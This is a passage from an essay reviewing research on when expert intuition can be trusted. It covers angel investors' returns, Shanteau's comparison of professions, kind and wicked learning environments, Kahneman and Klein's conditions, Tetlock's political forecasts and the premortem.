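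Rare successes also make skill hard to tell from luck. If one company in 100 becomes a spectacular success, 18% of investors who choose 20 companies at random will own at least one. An investor who is twice as good at finding them still has only a 33% chance. Many investors who have had such a success will therefore have been lucky. Huang mentions an investor who bought his house in Malibu with the profits from one company and who says he can sometimes decide within five to ten seconds of meeting someone, but one successful investment is very weak evidence that he can.

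In *The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk*, Huang (2018) concludes that investors' gut feel is not simply a rapid, unconscious impulse. Some investors told Huang that they consulted theirs only after months of research. Much of this gut feel would count as deliberation under the definitions used for most of the laboratory experiments.

*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) compared the returns of 255 angel investors on a European platform with what portfolios based on a machine-learning algorithm's predictions would have earned. The algorithm used information such as the founders' careers and the companies' early posts on Twitter to predict which companies would survive.

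| | Average annual return |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7.3% |
| All investors | 2.6% |
| Less experienced investors | 0.3% |
| More experienced investors | 5.2% |
| More experienced investors with low scores for three biases | 22.8% |

The average investor did worse than the algorithm, but a select group did far better. Blohm and colleagues did not record how anyone decided, so their study does not show that intuition explains that group's success. They also inferred the biases from the portfolios. For example, they treated a preference for more mature companies as a sign of loss aversion. If younger companies happened to do well in those years, investors who bought them would have appeared both less biased and more successful.

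The returns were also mostly on paper, because Blohm and colleagues used the platform's valuations of the companies rather than the prices at which investors sold their shares. With investments like these, a company that looks ordinary at the end of the study may later earn enough to cover the cost of all the others, and one with a high valuation may never find a buyer. One of the less experienced investors had the highest return in the study, 349% a year.

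## Comparisons across professions: when experience produces trustworthy intuition

Experienced angel investors on the European platform earned better returns than beginners, but experience doesn't help in every job. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed patients no better than psychology students did. A psychologist with 20 years of practice may form impressions of patients as quickly and confidently as a fire commander sizes up a burning house. Years of experience are therefore not enough to judge whose impressions to trust.

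### Where experts do well and badly

In the early 1990s psychologists held two opposing views of experts. Decision researchers kept finding flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists found experts better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in subjects that stay still, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarise the lists of professions that he drew up from earlier research:

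| Experts did well | Experts did well at some tasks and badly at others | Experts did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Nurses, physicians, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

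Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated good performance from bad. These are the main ones:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| the same task comes up repeatedly | each task is unique |
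| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell from only 21 professions which ones matter most. A grain inspector judges an object that stays the same, does so many times a day and can have a sample tested, while a psychiatrist has none of these advantages.

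The lists also rank performance in general, which is broader than intuition. Accountants and mathematicians do much of their work by slow calculation, so their success is weak evidence that their hunches are reliable. A profession may also look unskilled partly because its results are hard to measure. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, give this as one reason for low competence, along with poor feedback and a lack of accurate tools. They also note that expert knowledge and fast decisions do not always lead to better performance.

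### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, and he was always right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading typhoid himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

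Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a "wicked" learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to a "kind" one, where it is accurate and plentiful. Hogarth (2002) warns in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that people in wicked environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. The physician had years of practice and what looked like perfect feedback, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

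Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, describe the difference more exactly. They compare the setting in which a person learns with the one in which she uses what she has learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random variation, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who has learned from past applicants that a test predicts how well people do the job. Her experience could mislead her in several ways:

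- She has never hired anyone with a low score, so she doesn't know how low scorers would have done.
- The local university has lowered its admission standards without her realising, so this year's applicants are weaker than those she learned from.
- The people she hires get excellent mentors, who make them perform better than they otherwise would.
- She relies on something unrelated to the job, such as an applicant's appearance.

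Suppose an interviewer hires 20 of 100 applicants because she has a good feeling about them, and 14 of the 20 do well. She may conclude that her feelings are right 70% of the time. But if 56 of the 80 people she turned down would also have done well, she could have done equally well by choosing at random. She can't learn this from her own experience, however many people she hires, because she never sees how the people she turned down would have done.

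A shopkeeper who sells out has a similar problem. Suppose customers want either 80 or 160 coats each winter, with equal probability, and she stocks 100. Her records will show sales of 80 or 100, an average of 90, although the average demand is 120. If she then orders 90 coats a year, her average sales will fall to 85. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which people underestimated demand in this way even with training in the basic principles and rewards for accuracy.

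People can sometimes make a learning environment kinder. Hogarth and Emre Soyer let participants watch a computer simulate the outcomes of a random process, one after another, before answering probability questions that most people get wrong. The participants' answers were quite accurate. Flight simulators also give pilots quick feedback on emergencies they may never face in the air.

### The argument of Kahneman and Klein

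Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition. For this to work, the situation must contain valid cues to recognise, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. If both conditions hold, people with enough talent will eventually develop skilled intuitions. If either is missing, correct hunches are due to luck.

Experts don't need to be able to name the cues they rely on, but the cues must exist. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it. There is probably no public sign that a share is about to rise, because buyers who saw one would already have pushed up the price.

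A high-validity environment can still be quite uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as one, because a skilled player can recognise favourable bets even though she loses many of them. Someone who repeatedly makes even-odds bets with a 60% chance of winning has a 63% chance of being ahead after ten bets and a 97% chance after 100. When luck plays a large part, people need many results before they can tell a good habit from a bad one.

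The argument is too easy to apply in hindsight, because whenever experts do badly, someone can blame an unpredictable environment or a lack of practice. Statistical formulas provide a more independent check. If a formula predicts well and the experts don't, the cues exist and the experts haven't used them properly. Baseball seems to be an example. According to Kahneman and Klein, scouts had ample opportunity to learn how to judge players but overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to looks. But their feedback may have been worse than it seemed, since a scout can wait years to see how a teenager turns out and may never hear about the ones no team signed.

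The conditions also don't determine whether deliberation would do better. Hogarth describes a trade-off in which intuition may be biased, but deliberation fails when people don't know the right rule or misapply it, and mistakes become more likely as the analysis gets more complex. Someone who would botch the analysis can therefore do better with even mediocre intuition, while an expert can do worse by relying on skilled intuition when a simple calculation would answer the question.

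### Why confidence is not enough

People who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. Weather forecasters do much better. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players are almost as good at judging their chances. Both groups get quick, clear feedback on many predictions, so they have learned what 90% confidence should feel like. Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee accurate confidence, though. In Slovic's study, horse-race handicappers became more confident as they received more variables, but no more accurate on average.

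Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is unreliable because people can't tell where their intuitions come from. They give the example of Julie, a graduating college senior who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have replaced a hard question about her grades with an easier one about how precocious she was.

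Suppose the average grade is 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Julie's early reading was two standard deviations above average. A matching grade would be 3.8. But if the correlation between early reading and college grades is only 0.2, the best prediction is

3.0 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.16

The guess of 3.8 may come to mind as easily as a nurse's correct suspicion that a baby is ill, and a person can't tell the two apart by feeling alone. Like Kahneman's confident grades for officer candidates, the guess has to be checked against external evidence.

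Other people's confidence is also an unreliable guide. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein says that by the time executives reach high positions, they are good at making others confident in their judgement, even without a strong basis for it. Kahneman adds that organisations tend to promote lucky risk takers, who then see their success as proof of good intuition. If 1,000 managers each take five risks with an even chance of success, about 31 will succeed every time by luck alone.

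### Skill in one part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in the middle column of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be skilled at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) therefore recommend assessing experts on specific tasks, not on the general characteristics of experts.

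Financial analysts can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at a closely related part. Larrick and Feiler explain that an analyst can learn to value a company from its earnings, competitors and market growth. Predicting changes in the share price is harder, because the price already reflects what other skilled analysts know. American football teams face the same difficulty when they choose college players. Their staff judge talent much better than novices do, but no team consistently chooses better than the others, since they all employ good scouts.

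Some training in finance can be a handicap. In *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown asked finance students how likely it was that a company's share price would change by various amounts over the next quarter. The students would have been more accurate if they had called every range of outcomes equally likely.

Partial skill encourages overconfidence. A psychotherapist may see within an hour whether a remark has calmed a patient, and so may be right to trust her sense of what to say next. She may feel equally sure about how the patient will be doing in five years, although she seldom learns whether such predictions were right. Klein has found less overconfidence among engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists, who often refuse to give opinions outside their field. They get clear feedback, and their mistakes affect them directly.

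### Political forecasts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of experts in a low-validity environment. Over about 15 years, he collected forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated specialists. Their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such long-term forecasting is impossible. They give the example that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

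"Impossible" is too strong, however. In Tetlock's study, simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, predicted events better than the experts did, so the events must have been at least partly predictable.

Later forecasting tournaments further correct this picture, at least for shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest on questions that mostly had an answer within a year, such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The contest scored forecasts by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% had an error of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Each year the project identified the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, and most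 of them remained unusually accurate the next year, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky.

These forecasters' skill was mostly in deliberation. They looked up how often similar events had happened, broke questions into parts and revised their forecasts as news came in. The tournaments show that some political events are predictable a few months ahead, but they give little reason to trust hunches about politics.

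In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. The value of expertise depended on the question. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

### Simple rules where outcomes are unpredictable

Kahneman and Klein trust intuition where outcomes are predictable, while Gigerenzer recommends simple rules where they are not. These views are compatible because gut feelings and simple rules are different things. Kahneman and Klein explain when a person will have learned to recognise what is going on. Gigerenzer advises which prediction rule to use when past data are too scarce or unstable for a complex model. In those conditions, the complex model's variance reduces accuracy more than the simple rule's bias does.

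An investor who ignores her hunches about shares and uses the 1/N rule follows both pieces of advice. Kahneman and Klein prefer formulas to human judgement when cues are weak, and the 1/N rule is a simple formula.

Most simple rules, unlike 1/N, need the future to resemble the past in some way. Hogarth and colleagues point out that heuristics succeed when the setting in which people learned overlaps with the one in which they predict. A manager who treats customers as lost after nine months without a purchase will misjudge them if they start buying clothes only once a year.

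Gigerenzer's view of intuition is closer to Kahneman and Klein's than his praise of it suggests. He defines intuition as resting on long experience, and in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* he adds that learning from experience requires feedback. A professional tennis player may therefore have excellent intuitions about forehands and poor ones about investments. But Gigerenzer's definition doesn't exclude the hunches of the typhoid physician, who also had long experience and regular feedback, because it doesn't require the feedback to be accurate. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are the better test of whether to trust an expert.

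Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, try to connect Gigerenzer's heuristics with research on expertise. They consider problems that call for Bayes' rule, such as working out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. About 4% of people solve these problems when the figures are given as probabilities, and about 24% when they are given as counts, such as 8 out of every 10 women with cancer testing positive. Mathematically trained people can do well with either format.

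Fenwick and colleagues suggest that people acquire a set of mental tools through practice, come to use them automatically and learn which one suits which problem. This could explain how an expert applies a good simple rule without thinking. The idea is so far a research proposal about problems with known probabilities, so it offers no direct evidence about gut feelings under uncertainty.

### Four hunches

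Kahneman and Klein's conditions give different answers for a house fire, a sick newborn, a share and the politics of the next decade:

| Hunch | Are there valid cues? | Can the expert learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| A fire commander feels that a house is unsafe | Very probably, such as heat, noise and the effect of water | Yes, from many fires whose results appear within minutes |
| A nurse feels that a newborn is developing an infection | Yes, in combinations of early signs | Yes, from many infants, later test results and other nurses |
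| A trader feels that a share will rise | Almost none that the public can see | No, although prices provide constant feedback |
| A political expert feels that a government will fall within ten years | Few, and mostly weak | Hardly, since each lesson takes up to a decade |

A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse should act on that feeling at once. Few commanders see many floors collapse, so his sense of this danger may be less reliable than his sense of how a fire will spread. But he can order his crew out in seconds, and if he is wrong, they may lose only part of a house. Kahneman and Klein suggest that commanders also learn by talking about fires and imagining them, which is plausible but hard to test.

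The nurse's feeling is a good reason to examine the baby again and call a doctor. She doesn't need to have discovered every cue herself. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn from what others have found out, often through serious harm, as with poisonous mushrooms. The training programme based on interviews with neonatal nurses passed on knowledge in this way.

The trader and the political expert both fail the test, for partly different reasons. The trader gets more feedback than anyone else in the table, but if the cues are worthless, he learns only to see patterns in luck. The political expert may have some weak cues, but she can't make and check enough ten-year forecasts in one career to learn how much to trust them. She would do better to start from how often similar governments have fallen within ten years.

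### An expert in a new situation

People in a profession that meets both conditions can still have bad hunches in unfamiliar cases. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters at a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of the building's supports. A commander with 20 years of house fires has learned how long wooden floors last. If he expects the skyscraper to behave like the tall buildings he knows, he may keep his crews inside too long. His experience no longer fits the situation well, much like that of the personnel manager whose applicants have changed.

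Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is abnormal as one of the marks of real expertise, but they say people are poor at sensing whether their own hunches are skilled. The commander should therefore ask what is different about this building, which he may be able to see, and pay less attention to how sure he feels.

Klein and Kahneman disagree about how far to trust intuition when a problem is fairly unusual. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein says that major business decisions, such as entering a new market, don't have high validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman is warier of intuitions about anything the expert hasn't dealt with many times. They agree that people should examine a gut feeling before acting on it if they have time. Kahneman accepts that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition, but that doesn't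 make it accurate.

Klein and Kahneman also disagree about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thinks that judging whether an item applies in a confusing situation takes expertise. Kahneman thinks checklists are most useful where validity is low, because they can guard against overconfidence. To some extent they have different lists in mind. Kahneman's would cover the process, for example whether several reports all rely on one source, which an executive can check without knowing how the market will develop.

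A third dispute bears directly on information overload. Kahneman advises executives to postpone intuition, a lesson he drew from his army interviews, because an early number, such as a first guess at a company's value, will pull later estimates towards it. Klein replies that people need a quick first impression to decide which facts are relevant, and are overwhelmed without one. The army interviews support Kahneman, but the interviewers already knew which six traits to ask about. Someone who doesn't yet know what to ask may need Klein's first impression, provided she keeps looking for facts that don't fit it.

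### The premortem

Both men recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised for finding faults in a plan before anyone carries it out. Kahneman and Klein describe the steps:

1. The team members describe their plan.
2. They imagine that it has failed disastrously.
3. Each person takes two minutes to write down all the reasons for the failure.
4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

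As an organisation commits to a plan, people with doubts tend to keep quiet. In a premortem they can show how clever they are by spotting a problem that nobody else has noticed. The method uses the team's experience, and nobody has to say how confident they feel. It suits a company planning a new product, or a fire service planning for skyscraper fires, better than a commander who has 30 seconds to decide.

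The research on the premortem is encouraging but limited. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington to support the idea that people can think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain, though a longer list of reasons is not necessarily a better one. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did.

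Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and the experiment did not measure whether the premortem led to plans that worked better. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman guessed that a premortem will seldom make a company abandon a plan it is about to adopt, but will often lead to small changes that everyone recognises as useful. Since a premortem takes so little time, even a modest improvement would be worthwhile.
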